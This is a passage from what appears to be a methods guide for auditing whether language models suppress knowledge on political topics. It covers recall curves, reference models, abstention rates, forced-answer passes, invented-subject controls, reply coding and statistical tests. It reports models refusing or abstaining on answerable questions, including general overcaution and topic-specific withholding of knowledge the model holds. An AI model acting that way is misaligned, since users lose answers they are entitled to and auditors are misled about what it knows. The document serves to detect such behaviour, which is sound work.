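The solution is to fit the curve to the suspect model's own answers to control questions. Its size is then the same for every question, so the size term becomes part of a constant. A simple version is

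**P(correct) = σ(a + b log₁₀ E + d + t)**

where E is the exposure of the subject, measured by passages or page views. The constant a sets the overall level of recall, and so absorbs the effects of size, general caution and the developer's choice of training text. The slope b is how strongly recall depends on exposure. The term d adjusts for the domain, such as people or bridges, and t for the type of fact, such as a name or a year. A standard statistical method called logistic regression finds the values that best match the control answers.

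Suppose an auditor fits this curve to a few hundred control questions and gets a = −3 and b = 1.2. A subject with 1,000 passages then has z = −3 + 1.2 × 3 = 0.6, which gives a 65 per cent chance of a correct answer. If the model does slightly worse on people (d = −0.4) and much worse on years (t = −0.8), its chance of knowing what year something happened to a person with the same exposure is σ(−0.6), or 35 per cent. On 40 such questions, the curve without the two adjustments predicts 26 correct answers and the full curve predicts 14. If the model gets 13 right, an auditor who left out the adjustments would see a shortfall of 13 answers instead of 1.

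The domain term matters most in political audits, because the suspect subjects are usually people. Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4 often listed no facts about people, and they suspected a general effect of safety training. If the term for people were estimated from people who aren't under suspicion, the prediction would include that effect. Li found that models know the founding years of journals better than those of towns, which is a reason to estimate a separate t for each combination of domain and fact type if there are enough control questions.

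The curve also needs a lower limit above zero for questions that a model can often guess. If g is the probability of a lucky guess, the formula becomes g + (1 − g)σ(z). For four-option questions, g is about 0.25. For questions whose answers are countries or colours, the auditor can estimate g from the model's accuracy on the most obscure control subjects.

The fit must exclude the suspect questions, for the same reason that they must not be used to set the weights of a popularity score.

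The auditor should also check the curve against control questions that were not used to fit it. One way is to set aside a third of the control subjects, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with the model's answers about the subjects set aside, in each range of exposure. All the questions about one subject should go in the same group. Otherwise, if the model answers unusually many questions about one mayor correctly, some of those questions could end up in each group and make the curve look more accurate than it is.

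A harder check is to leave a whole category out of the fit. For example, the auditor can fit the curve to athletes, scientists and business people, then predict the answers about politicians from countries where nobody suspects suppression. If the curve predicts 60 per cent correct and the model gets 48 per cent, the curve overestimates accuracy on politicians by about 12 points. The auditor should then add politicians to the controls, and should not treat a 12-point gap on dissidents as strong evidence of suppression.

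This check is needed even when R² is high. Li fitted a line relating recall to size for 93 open models, with an R² of 0.91, then left out each model in turn and used the line to estimate its size from its recall. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but the estimate for Nemotron-70B was about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size.

### Where exposure tells an auditor little

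Some questions are too hard or too easy for exposure to make much difference. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and described accuracy in each tier with its own sigmoid:

**Tᵢ(N) = Lᵢ / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(log N − mᵢ)))**

Here N is the number of parameters, Lᵢ is the highest accuracy that models reach in tier i, kᵢ is the steepness of the curve, and mᵢ marks the size at which accuracy is half of Lᵢ. In the easiest tier, this midpoint is at such a small size that almost every model is already near Lᵢ. In the hardest tier, it is at a larger size than nearly all current models. Across the 93 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest.

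Tiers like these are useful for choosing control questions, but Li assigned questions to tiers partly by which of six models could answer them. An auditor who copies the method should leave the suspect model out of that group. Otherwise, a question that the model has learned not to answer could end up in a harder tier, where the model's failure to answer would look normal.

The curve can't reveal suppression where expected recall is very low. If it predicts 5 per cent correct on 40 questions, the auditor expects two correct answers and would see none about one time in eight by luck, so even complete suppression would look much like the normal result. If it predicts 80 per cent, the auditor expects 32 correct answers, and a score of zero would be very hard to explain by chance.

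Suppression is easiest to see at the ceiling, where the model ought to answer nearly everything, but the answers there give little information about the slope of the curve. In *Predictable Confabulations*, the correlation between quality and the number of works was 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did well on most topics whatever their size. If all the control subjects are famous, an auditor can predict recall for another famous subject but not for an obscure one. Controls should therefore cover the whole range of exposure among the suspect subjects.

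Exposure also has very little effect on some models. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models to list everything they knew about 600 subjects, which they divided into three bands by number of Wikidata statements. They measured recall as the share of facts from a reference collection that the model included in its list:

| Model | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|
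| GPT-5.4 | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled clearly more about the best-covered subjects. Llama 4 Scout recalled very little about any subject, so its curve would predict about 7 per cent for both a Nobel laureate and a village mayor. A result of 5 per cent for the laureate would then be unremarkable. Popularity can also be a weak predictor of recall when models are asked direct questions. Mallen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between popularity and correct answers for their best GPT-3 model, but only about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

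Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but on Li's questions it recalled about as much as a typical model with 18 billion. Li suggests that its developer trained it to refuse often. An auditor who sees a flat, low curve should therefore try asking in a different way before concluding that the model knows little. Direct questions usually work better than a request to list facts, because a model that lists only a few facts may still give others when asked about them specifically.

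The middle band in the table also barely differs from the lowest, even for the two better models. This may be partly because the researchers left out the most thinly documented subjects, so the results provide little evidence about them.

For the rarest subjects, predicted recall is low and estimates of exposure are unreliable, because page views hardly distinguish one rare subject from another. The resulting errors can be large. On climate change, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90, and the formula from *Predictable Confabulations* gives 0.91 for a model of its size. On school dropout prevention in rural areas, the topic with only 32 works, the formula gives 0.56, but the model scored 0.43. There is no reason to think anyone suppressed this topic. The model has a different design from the 16 used to fit the formula, which probably explains some of the error, but the formula worked well for the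 same model on a common topic.

An auditor who can choose which suspect subjects to test should start with those for which the curve predicts at least 50 per cent correct. For the labour organiser who appears on a dozen web pages, the curve may show only that failure is normal.

### Reference models as a second predictor

Exposure is a property of the subject, so no measure of it captures why one question about a subject can be harder than another. An auditor can detect these differences by putting the same questions to *reference models*. If several other models can't give a bridge's opening date, the suspect model's failure to do so is less surprising, even if the bridge is famous.

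In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of how well one model's failures predict another's. They collected 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and, for each fact, wrote one question in Arabic and one in English. They asked five open models, with between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters, every question eight times. A fact counted as known if the model answered correctly at least 75 per cent of the time, weak if it did so at least 25 per cent of the time, and unknown otherwise.

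Between 67 and 93 per cent of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the most popular tenth, at least 58 per cent were unknown. Wikipedia is a standard part of training text, so many of these facts probably appeared in the models' training data at least once, but evidently too rarely for the models to recall them.

To compare models, the researchers used *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 between unknown sets but only 0.16 to 0.61 between known sets.

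Large sets overlap heavily even by chance, so these figures may not mean that models share most of their ignorance and little of their knowledge. If one model fails on 90 of 100 questions and another on 85, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on about 76 or 77 and at least one will fail on 98 or 99, which gives an overlap of 0.78. Their known sets contain only 10 and 15 questions, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.06.

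Aijaz and colleagues made the same comparison with the real data. The overlap between unknown sets was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, and the overlap between known sets was 5 to 12 times, so relative to chance the models agreed more strongly on the facts they could recall. If one model recalls a fact, another is much more likely to recall it than an average fact, though often still not certain to.

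The same caveat applies to predicting one model's ignorance from another's. When one model didn't know a fact, a model from another family didn't know it either in 76 to 99 per cent of cases. But a forecast that the second model knew none of the facts would have been right only 4 to 22 percentage points less often.

A question that a reference model answers correctly is more useful to an auditor, because the correct answer shows that the fact was available to at least one developer and that the question makes sense. But it doesn't show that the suspect model should have known the answer. Suppose the suspect model knows 10 of 100 obscure facts and the reference model knows 15, with 7 in common. The overlap is 7 of the 18 facts known by at least one model, or 0.39, well within the range that Aijaz and colleagues observed. The suspect model then fails on 8 of the 15 questions that the reference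 model can answer, even with no suppression.

The researchers also compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. When the model with 31 billion parameters failed to recall a fact, the one with 12 billion also failed 98 per cent of the time. If this holds more widely, larger reference models are better for ruling questions out, since a smaller suspect model probably can't recall a fact that they can't. For setting an expected score, models of about the same size as the suspect are fairer.

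The study is limited to facts about one region from one encyclopedia. The models also answered the same questions and were graded against the same answer key, so any flaw in a question would make several models fail together. In the researchers' checks, the grading program misjudged between 4.6 and 13.4 per cent of answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones. Random variation in the answers does not explain why the known sets differed so much, though, because when the researchers tested one model twice, its two known sets overlapped at 0.87.

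An auditor can include reference models in the curve by adding a term c × R, where R is the share of them that answer the question correctly, and fitting c on the control questions. Reference models tend to answer questions about famous subjects correctly, so R will capture part of the effect previously attributed to exposure, and b will become smaller. The auditor should use the held-out controls to check that adding R improves the predictions.

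Reference models can also expose faults in the questions. If the curve predicts that nearly any model should know an answer, but every reference model contradicts the answer key, the key may be wrong. This is even more likely if the models all give the same answer.

### When reference models fail for the same reason

Reference models help only if their failures reflect how hard a question ordinarily is. If suppression has affected them too, including them hides the gap the auditor is looking for.

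Suppose that a Chinese model answers 15 per cent of 40 questions about dissidents correctly, while a curve based on exposure alone predicts 70 per cent. The auditor then adds to the curve's inputs the scores of two reference models from other Chinese developers, which also answer about 15 per cent correctly. On the control questions, the reference models scored this low only when the facts were obscure, so the curve's prediction for the dissident questions falls to perhaps 20 per cent. The gap between predicted and actual recall shrinks from 55 points to 5, even though the suspect model's answers and the evidence that its developer trained it to avoid the subject haven't changed.

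Shared training data can have a similar effect. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each quiz question in five text collections and compared the resulting rankings. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one collection was usually rare in the others. Aijaz and colleagues think common gaps in web text also explain why their models failed on the same facts, although they did not examine the training text.

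Five models that fail on the same question do not provide five independent pieces of evidence that it is hard, because they may all lack the same few web pages. If censors removed those pages before any developer collected them, every model will do badly and the question will look ordinarily obscure. Reference models can therefore help an auditor judge whether one developer did something unusual, but not whether censorship had already affected the text that every developer used.

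Models can also be related more directly, because developers often build a new model on an older one or train it on text from another company's model. The new model may then inherit the earlier model's gaps, refusals and mistakes. Li looked for such relationships by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer about rare facts that both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56 per cent of the time. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero.

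One exception was Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, a Mistral model and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 36 to 50 per cent of the time. Li thinks Baidu may have trained it on output from several other models. Many of Li's comparisons rest on a few dozen shared errors or fewer, so a high figure for one pair of models only suggests a common origin.

An auditor can run the same check on the control questions and treat any closely related reference models as one. Li found that models known to share the same weights usually gave the same wrong answer at least 30 per cent of the time, so 30 per cent is a reasonable cutoff. The auditor should leave out any relatives of the suspect model, because an earlier version of DeepSeek, for instance, may have the same suppression as the version under test.

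The auditor should also use reference models from companies in several countries, and calculate the prediction both with and without them. If the gap appears when the curve uses only exposure but disappears when the auditor adds models from the suspect model's country, those models may have the same suppression. If it disappears when the auditor adds models from elsewhere, the questions are probably harder than their exposure suggests. But foreign models may have been trained on less text in the suspect model's main language, so they should also answer control questions about that model's country. If they do well on Chinese athletes and scientists but badly on Chinese dissidents, a lack of text about China in general can't be the whole explanation.

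## Setting the expected rate of "I don't know"

The expected recall curve predicts how often a model will answer correctly, but not how often it will abstain. If the curve predicts 60 per cent correct answers for a set of questions, the other 40 per cent could be wrong answers, abstentions or a mixture. To judge whether a model abstains unusually often on questions about dissidents, an auditor also needs to know how often it would abstain out of ordinary caution on equally difficult questions where suppression isn't suspected.

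Leading models differ widely in how often they hold back when they can't give the right answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. On 1 November 2026, the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the model with the most correct answers, at 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong and left about 10 per cent unanswered or only partly answered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and wrong answers made up only 11 per cent of its failures, which implies that it left about 37 per cent unanswered or partly answered. When Fable 5.1 couldn't give the right answer, it held back about three times in ten, compared with nearly nine times in ten for Gemini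 4 Carbon.

Models from the same company can differ even more. On the three hardest of Li's seven tiers, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version gave wrong answers rather than abstaining in 98 to 99 per cent of their failures. For the smallest GPT-5 models, wrong answers made up only 3 to 4 per cent of failures. An auditor therefore can't base the expected abstention rate on another model's, even if both come from the same developer.

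The rate also depends on how hard the questions are. Let q be the chance that the model would be right if it had to answer. Let u be the share of questions it abstains on among those it would get wrong, and v the share among those it would get right. Then

**P(abstain) = u(1 − q) + vq**

Suppose a cautious model has u = 80 per cent and v = 10 per cent. On obscure questions with q = 20 per cent, it abstains 66 per cent of the time. On well-known subjects with q = 80 per cent, it abstains 24 per cent of the time. If its developer then trains it to avoid one of the well-known subjects, v for that subject might rise to 90 per cent, which would raise the abstention rate to 88 per cent.

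The simplest way to predict abstention is to fit a second logistic curve to the control questions, with abstention rather than a correct answer as the outcome. Comparing the curve's predictions with the model's abstention rate on the suspect subject shows whether the model abstains more often than expected. Determining whether the model could have answered requires separate estimates of u and v, which this curve doesn't provide.

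### Calibrated abstention

A model's abstention is *well calibrated* if it abstains more often as its chance of error rises. Such a model has a high u and a low v. This requires some ability to judge what it knows. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits two common measures of this ability to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct. P(IK) is its estimate, before answering, of the probability that it knows the answer.

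An auditor can expect even a model with good judgement of this kind to decline a few questions it would have got right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether abstention depends on anything beyond confidence. It controlled for two measures of the model's confidence and found that the correctness of the model's answer then predicted abstention no better than chance. A model is therefore as likely to abstain when it is unsure of a correct answer as when it is equally unsure of a wrong one.

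### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers have good reason to train models to abstain when they lack knowledge, and this training mostly affects answers about rare subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reviews earlier work in which such training improved calibration and accuracy on the questions models still answered, but reduced the number of correct answers overall.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, produced a large increase in abstention without targeting any subject. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 3,468 example conversations for post-training. For each factual claim in the example answers, they generated five questions and sampled two answers to each from the model. They kept the claim if at least two questions had an answer that supported it and no more than two had an answer that contradicted it. Another model then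 rewrote the examples without the rejected claims, and turned an example into a refusal if too little remained.

The researchers then asked both models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on the original conversations declined 4 times, and the one trained on the rewritten conversations declined 252 times. The first model had made things up about nearly all of those 252 people. On a second set of 500 subjects of many kinds, refusals rose from 2 to 55, and some of the refused subjects were well known.

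In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of refusals in the training examples at 302 and changed only the share of claims that the model already knew. The model declined 214 biographies when trained on only known claims, 13 when half the claims were unknown, and 4 when all were unknown. Apparently, the more the examples went beyond what the model knew, the more it learned to guess instead of declining.

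Ordinary post-training can have a similar effect. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model declined 9 of the same biographies after the first stage of post-training, 200 after the second and 229 after the last. An auditor who compared the first and last versions on little-known dissidents might see the abstention rate rise from almost zero to nearly half. If the rate rose just as much for little-known footballers, that would show the increase was not specific to dissidents.

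This kind of training also leads models to decline some answerable questions. On a test that mixed answerable questions with questions about things that don't exist, Becker and colleagues' model declined 79 per cent of the unanswerable ones, but 37 per cent of its refusals were on answerable ones.

### Instructions can change the rate

The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains as much as post-training does. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75 per cent, and on average they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got between 35 and 61 per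 cent of questions right, so the added line made them decline many questions they could have answered.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that merely offering an extra option could make models abstain on problems they could solve. Signs of the correct answer remained in the models' reasoning and in the middle layers of the network. The effect appeared during post-training and was stronger on harder problems and weaker in larger models.

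An auditor should therefore use identical instructions for suspect and control questions. The questions should also be similar in tone, because Ling and colleagues report that expressions of uncertainty in a prompt can cause abstention. If the suspect questions contain words such as "alleged" or "disputed", some of the controls should too.

### The forced-answer pass

The most direct way to find out what a model's abstentions conceal is to ask the same questions again and require an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, turned this into a measure of calibration. (They are a different team from the Pan and Xu who studied political censorship.) Their method has four steps:

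1. Ask every question with permission to abstain, and record each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.
2. Run the abstained questions again, with an instruction always to give an answer. This is the *forced-answer pass*. The prompt also contains ten example questions, all with answers.
3. Sort the questions into a two-by-two table, by whether the model abstained in the first pass and whether its answer was right or wrong. For abstained questions, use the forced answer.
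4. Use the four counts to estimate the *Refusal Index*.

The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability of abstaining and the probability of error:

**Refusal Index = Corr(rank(rᵢ), rank(wᵢ))**

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model abstains on question i, and wᵢ is the probability that its answer would be wrong. The formula ranks the questions by each probability and measures how well the two rankings match. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It counts both refusals and professed ignorance as abstentions.

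One run shows whether a model abstained on a question, but not how likely it was to do so. To estimate the index anyway, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for abstention and one for error. Together the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. The model abstains if the abstention score is above a cutoff, and errs if the error score is above another. The overall rates of abstention and error determine the cutoffs, which leaves ρ as the only unknown. A program finds the ρ that makes the four counts most likely and converts it into a rank correlation:

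**Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)**

The researchers tested 16 models on five datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the Refusal Index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A version of DeepSeek V3 scored 0.42. A model's developer mattered more to its score than its size or accuracy. As a check, the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the share of abstentions to estimate directly how readily the model declined it. Across models, a calibration score based on these estimates correlated at 0.85 with the Refusal Index.

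They also varied the prompt to make models more or less willing to abstain, and the index stayed fairly stable. The detailed results cover five models on SimpleQA. Across four prompts, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9 per cent of its mean, compared with 39 per cent for the abstention rate and 31 per cent for the share of correct answers. The index varied most for Gemma 3 12B, at 23 per cent.

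This stability is useful to an auditor because it suggests that extra caution mostly changes how many questions a model declines, and that the model still starts with those it is most likely to get wrong. Training a model to avoid a subject should disturb that order, because the model would also decline easy questions about the subject. Pan and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that the index may not work for refusals on safety grounds.

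### Comparing suspect and control abstentions

Suppose an auditor has 110 suspect questions about dissidents and 500 control questions about other people, with equal expected recall. The model abstains on 100 questions in each group. After the forced-answer pass, the results are:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, abstained | 12 | 88 | 12% |
| Controls, answered | 212 | 188 | 53% |
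| Suspect, abstained | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Suspect, answered | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Ordinary caution accounts for 12 correct answers per 100 abstentions, and the suspect questions produced 45. The gap is 33 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is

**√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.06**

or about 6 points. This treats every question as independent. If half of the suspect questions concern the same three people, the real uncertainty is larger.

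The comparison has to use abstained controls because a reasonably calibrated model abstains mainly on questions it finds hard. If the auditor compared the 45 per cent with the 53 per cent for answered controls, the model would seem to know slightly less about dissidents than about other people. The model gets 224 of all 500 controls right, which is also 45 per cent, so a comparison with the full set would show no gap. Neither comparison would show what is unusual about this model, which is that it declines questions about dissidents whether or not it can answer them.

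The Refusal Index shows the same pattern. It is about 0.59 for the controls, slightly higher than for any model in Pan and colleagues' study. It is about 0.06 for the suspect questions, but that estimate depends on only ten answered questions and could easily be far off. The index generally needs more questions than simpler measures, and it is undefined if a model abstains on everything. In a small audit, the share of correct forced answers is the better measure.

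The abstained controls must also match the suspect questions in exposure and question type, as they do for the recall curve. Otherwise, the gap could come from more famous subjects or easier guesses.

Pan and colleagues count a repeated abstention in the forced-answer pass as a wrong answer. This makes little difference on general knowledge, because most models rarely abstain again, but a model trained to avoid discussing dissidents might do so often. If 30 of the 55 wrong answers in the example were repeated abstentions, the model answered 70 questions and got 45 of them right, or 64 per cent. The auditor should therefore change the original method by reporting repeated abstentions separately and calculating the result both with and without them.

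A large gap shows that the model withheld more correct answers on the suspect subject than its usual caution would explain, but it doesn't show why. For example, a developer might have trained the model to protect the privacy of living people. Using historical figures as controls would then produce a gap with no political cause, so living people would be the right controls.

### A cautious model that looks suppressed

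General caution can closely resemble suppression. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of one set of Li's questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent of the same set. The questions covered subjects such as computer scientists and the founding years of institutions, but if they had all been about one government's critics, the increase would have looked like censorship.

The comparison does not prove that Sonnet 4 retained everything 3.7 Sonnet answered and merely withheld it. The older model's answers show only what that model could recall, and the two models may differ in their training text or in how well they retained it. Some of the older model's correct answers may also have been lucky, since it tended to guess where Sonnet 4 refused. Li says that the earlier answers make retained knowledge plausible but that the test can't measure it directly. Forcing Sonnet 4 to answer would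 have been more informative.

Pan and colleagues did run one, on SimpleQA. Sonnet 4 abstained on 85 per cent of those questions too, and got 58 per cent of its attempted answers right. Its Refusal Index of 0.52 tied for the highest of the 16 models, so it chose which questions to decline better than most models did. One would expect this pattern from a generally cautious model, but it does not rule out suppression of a particular subject, because a few dozen sensitive questions would hardly affect an index based on a broad set of facts.

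### Invented subjects as a zero-exposure control

An auditor can also ask about things that don't exist, to measure how a model responds when it has had no exposure to a subject. Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names for such things in *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and an invented conference was called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched for each name in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens and discarded any that appeared.

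Models often described these invented things as if they were real. Among six widely used open models, the share of replies that did so ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. On average, models treated the invented thing as real in 16.2 per cent of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant.

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented names can stand in for rare ones by comparing invented concepts with rare real concepts, which appeared no more than 15 times in the corpus, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with those for common ones. The kinds of abstention were also similar for invented and rare concepts. Abstentions on common concepts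 were more often responses that the concept exists but the question doesn't apply to it, for instance because it has no particular date.

Invented subjects therefore give an auditor a rough idea of how often a model abstains on the rarest subjects, where page views and document counts are least reliable. They don't give an exact rate, because a high correlation is possible even if a model abstains much more on invented concepts than on rare ones. Part of the correlation may also arise because some models abstain more on everything, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

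Invented events can also help show whether a model is reacting to a topic or just lacks facts about it. PhantomBench includes invented elections, historical events and social issues, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". An auditor could invent 50 strikes in China and 50 in France, with equally plausible names, and ask the same questions about each. The model can't know anything about any of them, so if it says it has never heard of the French strikes but declines to discuss the Chinese ones, the topic itself has probably triggered the refusals. The auditor should also try invented Chinese festivals, in case the model is more cautious about China in general.

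Invented people are harder to use because almost any believable full name belongs to a real person. If a model declines to describe someone with an invented name, the cause may be a safeguard for real people or ambiguity about which of several people the question concerns. PhantomBench has no category for invented people.

### Coding the answers

All these comparisons depend on sorting replies consistently. For an audit, five codes are enough:

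| Code | Example reply to "Who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize?" |
|---|---|
| Correct | Liu Xiaobo |
| Wrong | Barack Obama |
| Evasive | A paragraph on the history of the prize that names no winner for 2010 |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." |
| Professed ignorance | "I don't know who won that year." |

The last three all count as abstentions, but the auditor should record them separately because a combined total doesn't show why a model abstained. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-option questions, counted a reply as a refusal whenever its program could not extract a choice from it. That category combined policy refusals, expressions of uncertainty and answers in the wrong format. Most of the refusals were on questions that asked models to look up a word in a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright. Someone who saw only the total might have taken them for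 admissions of ignorance.

Some replies fit more than one code. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 36 per cent also made specific claims about related things. In 17 per cent of the 64, at least one such claim was false or concerned something that doesn't exist. A workable rule is to code a reply by whether it answers the question and to note any false claims separately. Under this rule, "I don't know who won the 2010 prize, but nobody from China has ever won it" is coded as professed ignorance, and the claim about China is noted because it matters to the audit.

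Searching for stock phrases misses many abstentions. In Moon's study, 12.7 per cent of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7 per cent abstained without doing so. A program that looked only for such declarations would have missed more than a third of the abstentions. Automatic matching can also mark correct answers as wrong because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted aliases. For example, the older spelling "Liu Hsiao-po" should count as correct.

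A language model can do most of the grading if people check a sample. Moon compared two graders with human-checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. The language model agreed with the labels on 97.1 per cent of the replies, and a rule-based program agreed on 83.8 per cent. In a political audit, the grader should come from a developer unconnected to the developer of the suspect model, and the auditor should test the grader on the sensitive questions. If the grader has learned to avoid the same subjects, it may mark accurate answers about them as wrong.

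The usual measure of agreement between coders is Cohen's *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If two people each code 90 per cent of replies as abstentions, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so an observed agreement of 91 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.5. Moon's language-model grader had a kappa of 0.95. Coders should work without knowing which model wrote a reply. Removing subjects' names where possible also helps, since a coder who expects censorship may read a vague answer as evasive if it is about a dissident but wrong if it is about a footballer.

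Finally, the auditor should ask each question more than once, because a model's replies often vary. If a model abstains on a question half the time, ten runs estimate that rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and 100 runs reduce the error to 5 points. More runs make the estimate for each question more precise, but asking 20 questions 100 times each still tests only 20 questions, and the auditor should calculate the uncertainty accordingly. Repetition can also make the forced-answer pass unnecessary for some questions. If a model abstains in 17 of 20 runs but gives the same correct and hard-to-guess answer in the other three, the auditor already knows that the model can produce it.

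## Testing whether a gap is too large to be chance

After coding the answers, the auditor can compare the number of correct answers on a suspect topic with the number that the expected recall curve predicts. The two rarely match exactly, even without suppression, so the auditor uses a statistical test to estimate how often a gap this large would occur by chance. The hardest part is deciding how much variation counts as ordinary.

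Suppose an auditor asks a model 60 questions about a banned protest movement. The curve gives the model a 55 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so the auditor expects 33 correct answers, but the model gets 18.

### The basic test

Hospital regulators have a similar problem. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes how national audits in England and Wales look for hospitals where unusually many patients die after heart procedures. A risk model estimates each patient's probability of death. The auditors add up these probabilities to get the hospital's expected number of deaths, then compare it with the actual number.

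The same method works with questions in place of patients. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of a correct answer to question i, and O is the number of correct answers, then

**z = (O − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))**

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is its standard deviation, or how much the count would typically vary by luck. In the example, the gap is 18 − 33 = −15 and the standard deviation is √(60 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 3.9, so z = −3.9. The *p-value*, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least this extreme, is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. It is one-sided, counting only shortfalls, because an unusually high score would not suggest suppression.

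The auditor can test abstentions the same way, taking the predictions from the abstention curve and checking whether the count is too high. With very few questions, or predictions close to 0 or 1, an exact calculation or simulation is safer than z.

### Scatter between topics

The basic test assumes that, for every unsuppressed topic, only chance separates the curve's prediction from the result. Hospital auditors have found that this assumption usually fails. In Pavlou and colleagues' data on 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals, the variance between hospitals was 4.39 times what chance alone would produce. The uncorrected test flagged several hospitals as unusual, but the corrected test flagged only two, one of which had fewer deaths than expected.

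Topics vary around a recall curve for similar reasons. One protest movement may have a distinctive name that makes it easy to identify, while another shares its name with a film. To allow for this, let τ be the standard deviation of ordinary topics' true recall around the curve. For n questions on one topic, the test becomes

**z = (O − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + n²τ²)**

If τ is 0.15, an ordinary topic with a predicted recall of 55 per cent could easily have a true recall of 40 or 70 per cent. The new term adds (60 × 0.15)² = 81 to a variance of only 14.85. The results for the 60 questions are:

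| Scatter between topics (τ) | Standard deviation of the count | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | −3.9 | 0.00005 |
| 0.15 | 9.8 | −1.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 5.3 | −2.8 | 0.0023 |

Asking more questions hardly helps when τ is 0.15. If the auditor asked 600 questions and the model again got 30 per cent right, z would be only −1.65, and no number of questions could take z past −1.67 at that score. More questions give a more precise estimate of the model's recall on this topic, but they don't change how much recall on ordinary topics varies around the curve.

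Better controls help much more. The scatter of 0.15 might come from control topics of every kind, including bridges and footballers. If the auditor uses only closely matched protest movements, the scatter might fall to 0.06. If the prediction stays at 55 per cent, z is then −2.8. The auditor should choose the controls before looking at the suspect results, to avoid the temptation to keep whichever set gives the larger gap.

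Another solution is to spread the questions over more topics. If the 60 questions covered ten banned movements, with the same average shortfall and a τ of 0.15, the movements' individual deviations would partly cancel and z would be −3.1. This tests a different claim, that the model does badly on banned movements in general, and it can't show which of the ten are responsible for the shortfall.

To estimate τ, the auditor takes control topics that were not used to fit the curve and subtracts the predicted share of correct answers, p, from the actual share on each. Some of the variance in these differences comes from luck, so the auditor subtracts p(1 − p)/n, the variance that luck alone would cause with n questions per topic. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.187 across topics with 20 questions each and a predicted share of 55 per cent, then τ² is 0.187² − 0.2475/20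 = 0.0226, and τ is 0.15.

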